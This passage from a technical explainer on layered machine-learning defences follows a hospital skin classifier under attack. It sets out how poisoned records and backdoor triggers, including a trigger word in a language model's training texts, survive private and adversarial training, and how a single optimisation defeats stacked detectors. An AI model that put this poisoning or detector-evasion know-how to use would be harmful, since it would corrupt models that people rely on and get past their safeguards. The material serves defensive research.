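Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by training a model on public data and then fine-tuning it privately on sensitive data. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, call this the state of the art for large models under privacy constraints. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. This would suit the hospitals, who could start from a classifier trained on public images. It suits a chatbot less well, because the public web contains a lot of personal information that the model may already have memorised.

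In theory, stronger privacy calls for a smaller clipping limit C, but Rehn and colleagues found that a larger one works better. They attribute the effects of clipping to changes in how much weight each example gets. Clipping shrinks the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from examples that the model still gets wrong. In the skin classifier, those could be the rare melanomas, so the hospitals would need to check accuracy on them separately.

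With enough participants, a model can be private and lose little usefulness. Daly and colleagues tested a new Gboard model against its predecessor, with 3.5 million devices in each group, and people typed equally fast with both. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, about a third of its predecessor's 0.641. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model's ε is about 4.7 and the old model's is about 8.3, and the guarantee covers a device's whole contribution, not just one message. Both models were private, so the test does not show how much privacy reduces performance compared with ordinary training.

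Part of the gain came from the protected hardware. Because the servers hold all the encrypted data before training starts, they can spread out each device's contributions evenly. In another English model, this cut the maximum number of times a device took part from eight to three, which lowered the noise multiplier σ needed for the same privacy budget from 9.54 to 5.16. Hiding the data during training and limiting what the model reveals are separate aims, but here a better method for the first reduced the noise needed for the second.

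### How differential privacy limits poisoning

The differential privacy guarantee also covers poisoned records. When δ = 0, k poisoned records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(kε), because adding each record multiplies it by at most e^ε. This property is called group privacy. The result can be anything the poisoner wants, such as the trained classifier labelling a certain harmless mole with a blue dot as a melanoma.

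Suppose that would happen in 0.1 percent of training runs without any poisoning, and that the hospitals train with ε = 0.1. Ten poisoned photographs can raise the probability by a factor of at most e^1, to 0.27 percent. Fifty can raise it by a factor of at most e^5, or 148, to about 15 percent. With 70 the factor is e^7, or 1,097, and the limit comes to 110 percent, so it no longer excludes anything. In general, if the result has a probability of p without poisoning, the bound becomes empty once

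k ≥ ln(1/p)/ε

For p = 0.001, that means 70 records at ε = 0.1, but seven at ε = 1 and four at ε = 2. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore offers almost no protection against someone who can put a few pages on the web. DP-SGD also has a δ above zero, which adds δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the limit. For 50 records with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this adds only 0.14 percentage points, but it grows about as fast as the main factor, e^(kε).

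The dishonest hospital in the example could poison 10,000 photographs. To keep the factor at e^1, the hospitals would need ε = 0.0001, and that much noise would leave the classifier almost nothing to learn from. They could instead make a whole hospital the unit of privacy, by clipping each hospital's entire update and adding noise to the sum. The dishonest hospital would then count as a single record, however many photographs it poisoned. But with ten hospitals and a model of ten million parameters, even σ = 1 would make the noise in each round about 316 times as long as the largest update a hospital may send. A keyboard maker can use a whole device as the unit because it trains on data from millions of devices.

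Private training may still weaken an attack that the formula no longer limits, because clipping stops a few poisoned photographs from dominating an update. The hospitals could rely on this only after testing it with attacks designed for clipped and noisy training. They would also have to test for evasion, because private training can make a model easier to fool with altered photographs.

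## Which attacks each layer leaves uncovered

Differential privacy is designed to limit leaks, but it also weakens some poisoning attacks. The other layers also help against some attacks they weren't designed to stop, and every layer has attacks it barely affects. In the table, "main" marks the layer to rely on first, "partial" means the layer hinders the attack or limits the damage, and "none" means the attack works about as well as before.

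| Attack | Preventive | Detection | Reactive | Privacy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | **Main**: adversarial training, for small changes | Partial: catches attackers who don't plan for the detector | Partial: retraining on photographs from past attacks | None: the guarantee covers training records, not inputs |
| Poisoning | Partial: voting outweighs a few bad records | **Main**: screening of records and updates | Partial: repair, after the harm | Partial: weakens small numbers of records |
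| Backdoor | Partial: voting, or training that damages the trigger | **Main**: screening, if somebody can inspect the data | Partial: repair, once somebody notices | Partial: weakens small numbers of records |
| Extraction | Partial: answers without confidence scores | Partial: flags artificial queries | Partial: a watermark helps to prove the theft | None: the copy needs only the answers |
| Membership inference | Partial: answers without confidence scores | None: one ordinary query is enough | Partial: withdrawing the model spares later victims | **Main**: differential privacy |
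| Reconstruction | Partial: answers without confidence scores | None: the strongest methods need no queries | Partial: withdrawal, unless the attacker has the parameters | **Main**: differential privacy and secure aggregation |

These ratings are judgements, and they depend on the system. In federated learning, only the dishonest hospital can inspect its own photographs, so detection gives only partial protection against poisoning and backdoors. No layer is the main protection against extraction, because the rival buys the same answers as the clinics.

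### The skin classifier with one layer at a time

If the hospitals rely on prevention alone, they train the classifier on adversarial photographs with a limit of 8/255, and the interface returns a diagnosis without a confidence score. The dishonest hospital gets through in the first round of training because nobody checks its update. The fraudster has to wait for the finished model. Even if that model is as robust as the best CIFAR-10 model, about one altered photograph in five can succeed within the limit, and the fraudster can also crop or blur the picture, which the limit doesn't cover. The rival starts collecting diagnoses with its first paid query, and the missing scores only mean that it must buy more diagnoses. Prevention hinders the employer most, because without a score its only clue that a photograph was in the training data is a correct diagnosis, which is weak evidence.

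With detection alone, the hospitals filter updates, run feature squeezing on incoming photographs and monitor each account's queries. The dishonest hospital again gets through in the first round, with an update just inside the filter's limit. The fraudster gets through with the first photograph designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. If the rival has enough real skin photographs, its queries look like any clinic's from the first one.

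An employer needs only one ordinary query per job applicant and analyses the answer on its own computer, so an input filter has nothing unusual to detect. Feature squeezing flagged about 4.9% of harmless CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, an employer checking 1,000 applicants would set off about 49 alarms, and so would a clinic sending 1,000 photographs of its patients, so the number of alarms would not distinguish them.

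If the hospitals have only reactive measures, all four attackers succeed at the first attempt, and the outcome depends on how soon somebody finds out. Insurers may notice the fraudster's claims within days. Somebody may discover the rival's copy when it goes on sale, but nobody is likely to discover what the employer did.

The dishonest hospital's backdoor may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on simple classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The backdoors worked on 96.7 to 100 percent of the images with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. In one test, accuracy rose slightly. Hospitals that watched only the classifier's accuracy would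 have no reason to start a repair.

In the last run, the hospitals use secure aggregation and differentially private training with ε = 1 for each photograph. This finally stops the employer in most cases, although the guarantee is too loose to give much protection to a patient with five photographs. The dishonest hospital still gets through in the first round, because the server cannot read its update and, if each hospital clips its own gradients, the dishonest one can skip the clipping. The fraudster gets through with the first successful alteration, because the guarantee doesn't limit how much a changed pixel can affect a diagnosis. The rival again gets through with its first query.

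Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine learning security and privacy* that one successful attack can lead to another, for example when poisoning makes membership inference possible. In the hospitals' case, the rival's attack could help the fraudster, who could practise on the rival's copy.

### A backdoor in an adversarially trained model

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes, often doesn't make it ignore a backdoor's trigger. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5 percent of the training images, choosing only images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct.

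Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 0 to 48.9 percent, but it also raised the backdoor's success rate on test images with the sticker from 64.1 to 99.9 percent. On ImageNet, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 3.9 to 65.4 percent. When Weng and colleagues poisoned 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10, a certified defence provably protected about a quarter of the test images against small changes, but the backdoor still worked every time.

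Weng and colleagues examined which pixels most affected each model's answers. The adversarially trained model relied more on large features that a person would also recognise, and a sticker that always appears with the same label is such a feature. Changing each pixel value by 8/255 can't hide the sticker, so the model never learns to classify images without it. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review suggested a narrower reading, that robust models more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the image's class.

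Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that whether adversarial training stops a backdoor depends on which changes the model trains against. With the usual limit on changes to each pixel value, a corner patch on CIFAR-10 still worked every time at 12/255. It stopped working at 16/255, but ordinary accuracy dropped to about 70 percent. When they instead trained a model against attacks that moved pixels without changing their values, the patch worked on only 3 percent of images and ordinary accuracy was 84 percent.

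Moving pixels did not work well against a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, but training with a limit of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.5 to 4.6 percent. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving pixels works better against a patch because it easily distorts the patch. If so, adversarial training stops a backdoor when the permitted changes can damage the trigger.

A blue dot beside a mole is a patch, so it would probably still work if the hospitals chose the usual pixel limit, which is the natural choice against the fraudster. Gao and colleagues also trained against both kinds of change at once, which reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97.2 to 2.4 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.4 to 81.6 percent. The same loss of accuracy at the hospitals' interface would mean about 12,800 more wrong diagnoses a day.

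Poisoning without a trigger can also get past adversarial training. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites Wen and colleagues, who designed poisoned records to lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models.

### Private training against 67 and 3,367 poisoned records

Differential privacy guarantees protection against only a few poisoned records, but private training can weaken larger attacks in practice. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) measured this effect in *AMULET*. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on 67,349 short texts from film reviews to judge whether each text was positive. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the texts and changed the labels of those texts to the one they wanted. The table gives the share of test texts with "cf" that received that label.

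| Poisoned texts | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The measured protection was still almost complete at 67 poisoned records, far more than the guarantee covers, but had disappeared at 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise suppress a small group of unusual records, but the effects of thousands of records that push the model in the same direction add up. A developer who had tested only one of these amounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. The protection reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and 2 points at ε = 8.

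The attack was also standard, so a poisoner who planned for private training might need fewer records. Gao and colleagues tested private training on CIFAR-10 with at least 500 poisoned images, and the backdoors still worked on 75.5 percent of images on average. The dishonest hospital can poison 10,000 photographs, far more than private training withstood in either experiment.

Encryption gives no protection against poisoning, because it preserves the values it hides. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, hospitals A, B and C had updates of 5, 8 and 2, and the server received 23, 35 and 57. Suppose B doctors its update, changing it from 8 to 48. With the same masks, it sends 48 − 37 + 64 = 75. The server adds 23, 75 and 57 to get 155, which wraps around to 55, the sum of 5, 48 and 2. The 75 looks as random as the 35 did, and all 40 units that B added reach the model. Maaroof (2025),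 in *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, accordingly recommends homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation against inference attacks.

### Copies of the model and properties of the dataset

Maaroof, whose text adapts NIST's taxonomy, also warns that differential privacy offers limited protection against model extraction and property inference. In property inference, an attacker works out something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of photographs that show dark skin. The attacker can train models on datasets with different shares and see which model the hospitals' classifier resembles most.

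Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the share is 20 or 50 percent of 100,000 photographs. Two such datasets differ in at least 30,000 photographs. With ε = 1, the guarantee allows the probability of any result to differ between them by a factor of up to e^30,000, which is no limit in practice. Waheed and colleagues know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against property inference. Duddu and colleagues note that a formal guarantee exists for database queries, but that adapting it to machine learning is still an open problem.

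Extraction also survives defences from other layers. Waheed and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same answer as the original. When they removed 40 percent of the records used to train a model on census data, as a defence against poisoning, the original's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 77.6 percent, but the copy's fidelity stayed at about 99 percent. Adversarial training did not prevent copying either. On pictures of clothing, fidelity rose from 92.4 to 96.2 percent as they trained the original against larger changes to the pictures. The copies became less accurate in these experiments, but only because the originals had.

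### How one layer hands over to another

Layers can cover one another's gaps if the people who run one of them pass on what they find. Suppose fraudsters send 40 photographs with the blue dot each day and a filter refuses 85 percent of them. The other six produce false diagnoses. If nobody follows up on the refusals, this continues until the backdoor is removed from the model, which means 2,190 false diagnoses in a year. If staff review the alarms, notice the blue dot within a day and repair the model in two more days, there are 18 false diagnoses in total.

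A detector that finds a backdoor in a finished model does not remove it, as Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Wu and colleagues describe the missing step, which is to discard or purify the model. The hospitals also need to keep the photographs they refuse. Deleting them can make the repair harder, because the tool that traces poisoned training records starts from a photograph that the model got wrong.

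Weng and colleagues used a reactive repair to close the gap that prevention had left in their adversarially trained models. The repair works out the trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's label. It then adds this pattern to correctly labelled images from every class and trains the model a little more, so that the pattern no longer predicts any label. This cut the sticker's success rate from 99.9 percent to 0 on CIFAR-10 and from 65.4 to 1.1 percent on ImageNet. But Niu and colleagues warn that most methods of this kind can't handle triggers that vary from image to image.

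A traced attack can also become training material. Niu and colleagues noticed that when they altered images to fool a backdoored model in any way at all, the model usually gave them the backdoor's target label. The altered images also had internal features similar to those of images with the trigger. Their method uses this similarity to remove the backdoor:

1. Alter images to fool the backdoored model, and train it further on them with their correct labels. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.
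2. Use the improved model to find poisoned images in the defender's own data.
3. Make the model unlearn the poisoned images, instead of just discarding them, and repeat.

As the backdoor fades, the first step turns into ordinary adversarial training, so the repair also trains the model to resist evasion attacks. Niu and colleagues report that the method outperforms the leading backdoor defences and is competitive with the most advanced defences against evasion. The hospitals could not use the target label as a warning sign, though, because their classifier has only two diagnoses, and any photograph that fools it gets the wrong one whether or not there is a backdoor. They could still add correctly labelled photographs from past frauds to the next round of training. Otherwise, a newly trained model may well make the same mistakes.

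Finally, a bound on each record's influence reduces the amount of poison that a repair has to find. In the earlier example of 50 voting models, no ten poisoned photographs could change a diagnosis decided by 36 votes to 14. If the dishonest hospital added 300 and the tracing tool found 96.8 percent of them, about ten would remain, and the diagnosis would be guaranteed not to change. In the experiment with film reviews, private training made even 67 poisoned texts nearly harmless, but this was measured on only one task and is not guaranteed. Without a bound, the hospitals can't know how many poisoned photographs they can safely miss, and may have to discard everything the suspect hospital supplied.

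The target for tracing should be a number of poisoned records rather than a percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples a language model had been trained on, not on their share of the data. An investigator who finds 99 percent of 10,000 poisoned texts leaves 100 behind, and 67 were enough to control the undefended model almost every time.

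## Whether stacked layers protect better than one

The case for defence in depth, or stacking several safeguards, runs as follows:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. The layers fail on different attacks.
3. An attacker cannot prepare for all the layers at once.
4. Therefore few attacks get past all of them.

Each layer stops some kinds of attack but not others. An input filter lets nearly every membership query through, so adding one to a privately trained classifier barely changes the employer's chances of learning whether someone's record was in the training data. How much stacking helps also depends on how much the layers' failures overlap and on what an attacker can prepare for.

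### How far the failures overlap

Suppose the fraudster alters 1,000 photographs and, even after adversarial training, 300 of them fool the skin classifier. Suppose also that a detector misses 100 of the 1,000. The fraud works only with photographs that both fool the classifier and get past the detector, and these two counts don't determine how many do both.

If the failures are independent, the detector misses 10 percent of the 300, so 30 photographs succeed, or 3 percent of the total. If all 100 photographs that the detector misses are among the 300, then 100 succeed, or 10 percent, and the adversarial training adds nothing to the protection the detector gives alone. In the best case, the two groups don't overlap and no photograph succeeds.

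For failure rates a and b, with a correlation of ρ between the failures, the share of attacks that pass both layers is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

which here is about 0.03 + 0.137ρ. A correlation of 0.2, which sounds weak, nearly doubles the figure to 5.7 percent.

The hospitals can measure the overlap by running the detector only on photographs that fool the hardened classifier. A miss rate of 10 percent on those photographs would suggest that the two layers fail independently, while 33 percent would mean that every photograph the detector misses also fools the classifier.

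Overlap matters even more with many layers. Five independent layers that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss 0.032 percent, or about one in 3,000. Suppose instead that 5 percent of attacks have some property that defeats all five layers, and the other failures are independent. Each layer still misses 20 percent overall, but just over 5 percent of attacks get past all five, and a sixth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

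*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measured such overlap on CIFAR-10 for three detectors not designed to be combined. Gong's team trained a second network on the images themselves, Metzen's team trained one on the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's team measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training images.

| Images designed to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
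|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

If each detector missed 10 percent of attacks independently of the others, all these figures would be near 10 percent. However, the figures don't show whether the detectors miss the same attacks or are simply weak. Carlini and Wagner had found Feinman's distance measure useless on CIFAR-10, so the 96 and 92 percent may only mean that it misses almost every attack. Either way, an attacker who fools Gong's detector gets past Feinman's with almost no extra effort.

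### Attackers who plan for every layer

The rates of 30 and 10 percent are averages over the attacks that the developers tried, and an attacker can choose the ones that work best. Feature squeezing, for example, missed most of the images from one older attack. Suppose the fraudster finds an alteration that fools the classifier half the time and gets past the detector 80 percent of the time. Even if the failures are independent, 40 percent of the altered photographs succeed, compared with 3 percent before.

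Preparing for several defences at once is often easy, because an attacker can combine them into one function and search that. He and colleagues did this to a defence for MNIST digits that consists of one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its designers had assumed that nobody could fool all of them together. The attack looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum small:

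‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

Here t is the wrong digit the attacker wants, J measures how far classifier Fⱼ is from outputting t, and c sets how much weight this gets relative to keeping the change small. The sum runs over every classifier that can output t. For every image tested, He and colleagues found a version for which all these classifiers output t. The average ℓ₂ change was 2.50 with the defence, up from 1.38 without it.

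They attacked the three detectors in the table in a similar way, searching for changes that kept the highest of the three alarm scores below the threshold. The average change needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18. A change of 0.18 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by less than one brightness level out of 256.

The combined system raises an alarm whenever any of the three detectors does, so it also raises more false alarms. If each detector independently flagged 1 percent of harmless photographs, the hospitals would get about 2,970 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. In return, the system would force the fraudster to make a change, but that change would still be invisible.

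Feature squeezing combines methods that should complement each other, since reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, fooling the combination required a change 23 percent larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the average change was smaller for the combination, at 0.601 against 0.945. This probably reflects a better search by the attacker rather than a weaker defence, because an image that passes the combined check will nearly always fool colour reduction too. The lower figure also shows that these measurements overestimate how much an attacker has to change. The study drew only 100 test images from each dataset, but the attacks on all the combinations succeeded on every image tried.

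Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 also combine several models. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with ℓ∞ limits.

| How the models differ | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each answers a different yes-or-no question about the class | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| Training encourages them to differ on the wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
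| Each uses a different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

Attackers could break the second of these ensembles without any special insight into diversity. Tripling the size of the search steps cut its accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, and running 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Repeated attempts and another standard attack removed the remaining accuracy. Against the models with different precision, the attack averaged their probabilities, although the defence takes a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

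Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks also get past most of the published defences for language models that they tested.

These results are strong evidence against stacking several defences against altered inputs, but weaker evidence against combining different layers. The fraudster can treat a classifier and a detector as one function because both process the same photograph within a second. A poisoner must choose its photographs before the hospitals screen them, train on them and perhaps unlearn them months later, so it has less chance to adjust the attack to each step. It can still plan for the steps it knows about, and hardly anyone has measured how well such combinations work. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers designed most AI defences for standalone models, and they list combining defences across layers as an open challenge.

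### What an extra layer costs the attacker

Extra layers may force a determined attacker to make more attempts before getting through. A fraudster with a 3 percent success rate needs about 33 attempts on average, compared with 10 at a 10 percent success rate, and most failed attempts set off an alarm.

Suppose the hospitals suspend an account after ten alarms. If their only defence is a detector that misses 10 percent of attacks, the fraudster has a 65 percent chance of succeeding before the suspension. If adversarial training also stops 70 percent of attacks, independently of the detector, the chance falls to 28 percent. If every attack the detector misses also gets past the adversarial training, the chance stays at 65 percent.

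Like other monitoring of queries, this fails if the fraudster practises on a copy of the model or opens new accounts.

Extra layers also force the attacker to compute more. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining many weak defences, each of which transforms the image in its own way and passes it to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. According to the paper, two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attacker, but those in a larger, more diverse set can cover one another's weaknesses.

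But most of the extra work falls on the defender. Against 50 such classifiers, the fraudster needs 50,000 gradient computations for a 1,000-step search on one photograph, or 500,000 a day for ten hostile photographs. The hospitals would have to run all 50 classifiers on all 100,000 daily queries, for a total of five million runs. Even if a gradient computation takes three times as much work as a run, the hospitals do over three times as much work as the fraudster.

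*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical rule of thumb for how much computation a defender needs. If the attacker can use T units, about T² is enough to build a defence, provided the task has one. An attacker with a million units would therefore call for up to about a trillion. The defender may need less than T², and the rule ignores constant factors, so a hospital can't use it to set a budget. But it gives no reason to expect that defenders can win by using only slightly more computation than attackers.

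### A certified part inside a larger system

A certified defence's guarantee does not depend on the attacker being ignorant of the defence. But when randomised smoothing is combined with other layers, whether its guarantee still holds depends on the order of the steps.

If the hospitals round pixel values before a photograph reaches a smoothed classifier, an attacker could get outside the classifier's guarantee with a change to the original photograph far smaller than the certified radius. With eight rounding levels, spaced 1/7 apart, a tiny change to a value near a rounding boundary can become a change of about 0.14. If this happens to 21 values, the ℓ₂ change after rounding is √21/7, or about 0.65, which is outside a certified radius of 0.64.

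The hospitals can avoid this by adding the noise to the original photograph, then rounding and classifying each noisy copy. The proof works for any classifier f, so f can include the rounding step, and the guarantee again covers changes to the original photograph.

A detector in front of the smoothed classifier weakens the guarantee in a different way. A small change still can't produce a different diagnosis, but it might cause the detector to reject the photograph. The hospitals can then promise only the same diagnosis or none, which protects integrity but not availability.

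Attackers can also go outside the certified limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, in which Ghiasi and colleagues changed images by more than the limit without people noticing. The defence then certified the wrong answer. The theorem still holds, because it covers only small changes to whatever image the classifier receives. But if the hospitals took a large certified radius as a sign that a photograph was genuine, the same attack would defeat both the classifier and the check.

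### Hidden and varied defences

An adaptive attack requires knowledge of the defence, so the hospitals might keep theirs secret. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the value of knowing only whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples.

One study tested nine attacks across 181 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack altered images to fool a substitute model, then sent them to a different target model that the attacker had never queried. The attacks generally worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the error rate of defended targets by up to 4.6 percentage points when computed on an undefended substitute, and by up to 17.2 points when computed on a defended one.

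Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of models as a game. The table shows how often the target misclassified ImageNet pictures under one of the stronger attacks, including pictures it would have misclassified without the attack.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce the choice does best with a defended model. The attacker responds with a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. The best probability q of doing so makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

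58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 percent, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. If the same difference applied to the hospitals' ten hostile photographs a day, it would prevent about 12 wrong diagnoses a year.

Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and added 0.18 points on ImageNet. These effects are small, and the hospitals would sometimes have to run an undefended classifier to benefit from secrecy. If the fraudster found out when the classifier was undefended, far more attacks would succeed.

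The study doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from knowing exactly which defence it faces, and that gain could be much larger. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that choosing at random among several defences would help more than choosing at random between a defended and an undefended model, but they did not test this. An attacker who knows the options can average the gradient over them, a standard technique against randomised defences. Secrecy also makes it harder for independent researchers to examine the defence, and they might find a weakness before a fraudster does.

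### Computing after the input arrives

A defender can also act after the input arrives. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared defenders who only flag hostile inputs with defenders who may also replace the model's answer. They proved that the two are equally powerful for classification, using a conversion that is fast, unlike Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers. They also constructed a generative task, meaning one with many valid answers to each input, where defenders can succeed by replacing answers but provably cannot by flagging alone.

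In October 2026 Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss retitled the paper and refocused it on the difference between a model that the defender fixes and publishes in advance and a defence that computes after seeing the input. In one of their constructions, each ordinary input contains a bit y, an encrypted copy of y and the public key used to encrypt it, and the correct label is y. A model can learn to read the visible bit. The attacker replaces that bit with a random one, but the correct label is still the encrypted one. No efficient defender can read the encrypted bit or detect the mismatch, so the defender's answers are wrong about half the time, however many defences it stacks.

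The main result is more encouraging for defenders. It concerns an artificial generative task in which every question contains a snapshot of the same long computation and a short proof that the snapshot is genuine. Extra processors don't speed this computation up much. A snapshot taken after ℓ steps has level ℓ. A valid answer is any genuine snapshot from at least √ℓ steps later, so an answer can serve as the next question.

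Suppose the developer can run S = 1,000,000 steps of training. The published model can store snapshots up to about that level and return them as answers. The attacker asks an easy question, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats. Each answer is at least √ℓ steps ahead of its question, where ℓ is the question's level. After about 2,000 rounds, the questions pass the level training could reach, and the model gives an invalid answer. The attacker then submits the question that caused the failure.

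Half of all ordinary questions arrive encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts the hard question as well, so the defender cannot refuse it for being too advanced. The task stays solvable because anyone can compute on the encrypted snapshots without decrypting them.

A defender who waits for the question can take the snapshot in it and continue the computation for about √S steps, here 1,000, so it doesn't need a stored answer. An attacker whose budget is also of order S cannot produce a genuine snapshot far beyond that level, so these few extra steps are enough. No model published in advance can match this defence, even if it comes with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs.

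The proof needs several assumptions:

- Secure encryption exists that allows computation on hidden data and can tie keys to identities.
- Some long computations resist being sped up by parallel processors.
- Short proofs exist that a party can update after each step of a computation.
- The published model spends far fewer than √S steps on each answer.

Cryptographers widely study assumptions like the first three. The limit on the published model matters most for interpreting the result, because a model allowed 1,000 steps per answer could presumably continue the computation itself. A companion theorem replaces computing steps with training examples. If training uses K examples, the defender needs only about √K fresh ones after the question arrives. This version relies on digital signatures and on proofs that reveal only that a statement is true.

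No separation of this kind exists for classification. If a slower check labels a lesion harmless and the published skin classifier labels it melanoma, at least one is wrong, so the defender can build the check into a flagging rule and publish the rule with the model. Two different answers to a generative question may both be valid, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

The theorem also supports stacking less than it first appears to. The defence that computes afterwards doesn't use the published model, so it replaces that layer instead of adding to it.

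Tests on real systems have given mixed results. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite a 2022 evaluation in which Croce and colleagues tested image defences that adapt to each input. None improved on fixed defences under adaptive attack, and all made classification take more computation. For language models, Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning improved robustness against many kinds of attack, though attackers could sometimes cut the reasoning short or divert it. McDonald and colleagues found in 2026 that extra computation helps mainly on inputs that training had already made the model robust to. If so, extra computation strengthens the preventive layer where that layer already works but does little to close its gaps.

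## When one defence weakens another

A new defence may undo one that is already in place. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, call this a conflict and trace it to two causes. Sometimes the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a watermark is often a backdoor, so a method that removes backdoors can remove the watermark. In other cases the later defence overwrites what the earlier one changed, as when pruning deletes parameters that adversarial training had set.

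Two defences are aligned if neither affects the attack the other guards against, if the earlier one makes the later one's task easier, or if the earlier one already provides everything the later one would.

### Predicting conflicts with DEF\CON

Eleven defences form 55 pairs, and testing each pair means training models. A common rule of thumb avoids the tests by allowing one defence at each stage: before, during and after training. Duddu and colleagues propose a procedure called DEF\CON instead, which needs only a few facts about each defence:

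1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset. They are compatible if it changes only some records or answers, or nothing.
2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier one make use of a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the later one reduce that weakness, on purpose or by accident? If so, they conflict.

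Suppose the hospitals add watermark images to the training data and then use adversarial training. The rule of thumb allows this pair because the two measures act at different stages. Under DEF\CON, the hospitals go on to the second question and note that the watermark is a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues list adversarial training among the methods that suppress backdoors, so the answer to the third question is yes, and the two measures conflict. Szyller and Asokan had found this conflict by experiment in 2023.

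The researchers score both methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method correctly recognises. On eight pairs with known results, DEF\CON recognised four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, which gives (80 + 100)/2 = 90 percent. The rule of thumb recognised four compatible pairs and no conflicts, which gives 40 percent.

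A further test covered 30 new pairs of defences, using faces and small pictures of clothing. DEF\CON recognised all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts, a balanced accuracy of 81 percent. Different settings removed one of the missed conflicts, which raised the score to 86 percent. The rule of thumb scored 36 percent.

That is a weak baseline, because a rule that called every pair compatible would score 50 percent on both tests. The eight known pairs are also not an independent test, since Duddu and colleagues refined DEF\CON using the same earlier work. All five conflicts it detected among the new pairs involve a backdoor-based watermark followed by a method that removes backdoors. The results show that DEF\CON can detect this one kind of conflict, but they are much weaker evidence that it can detect others.

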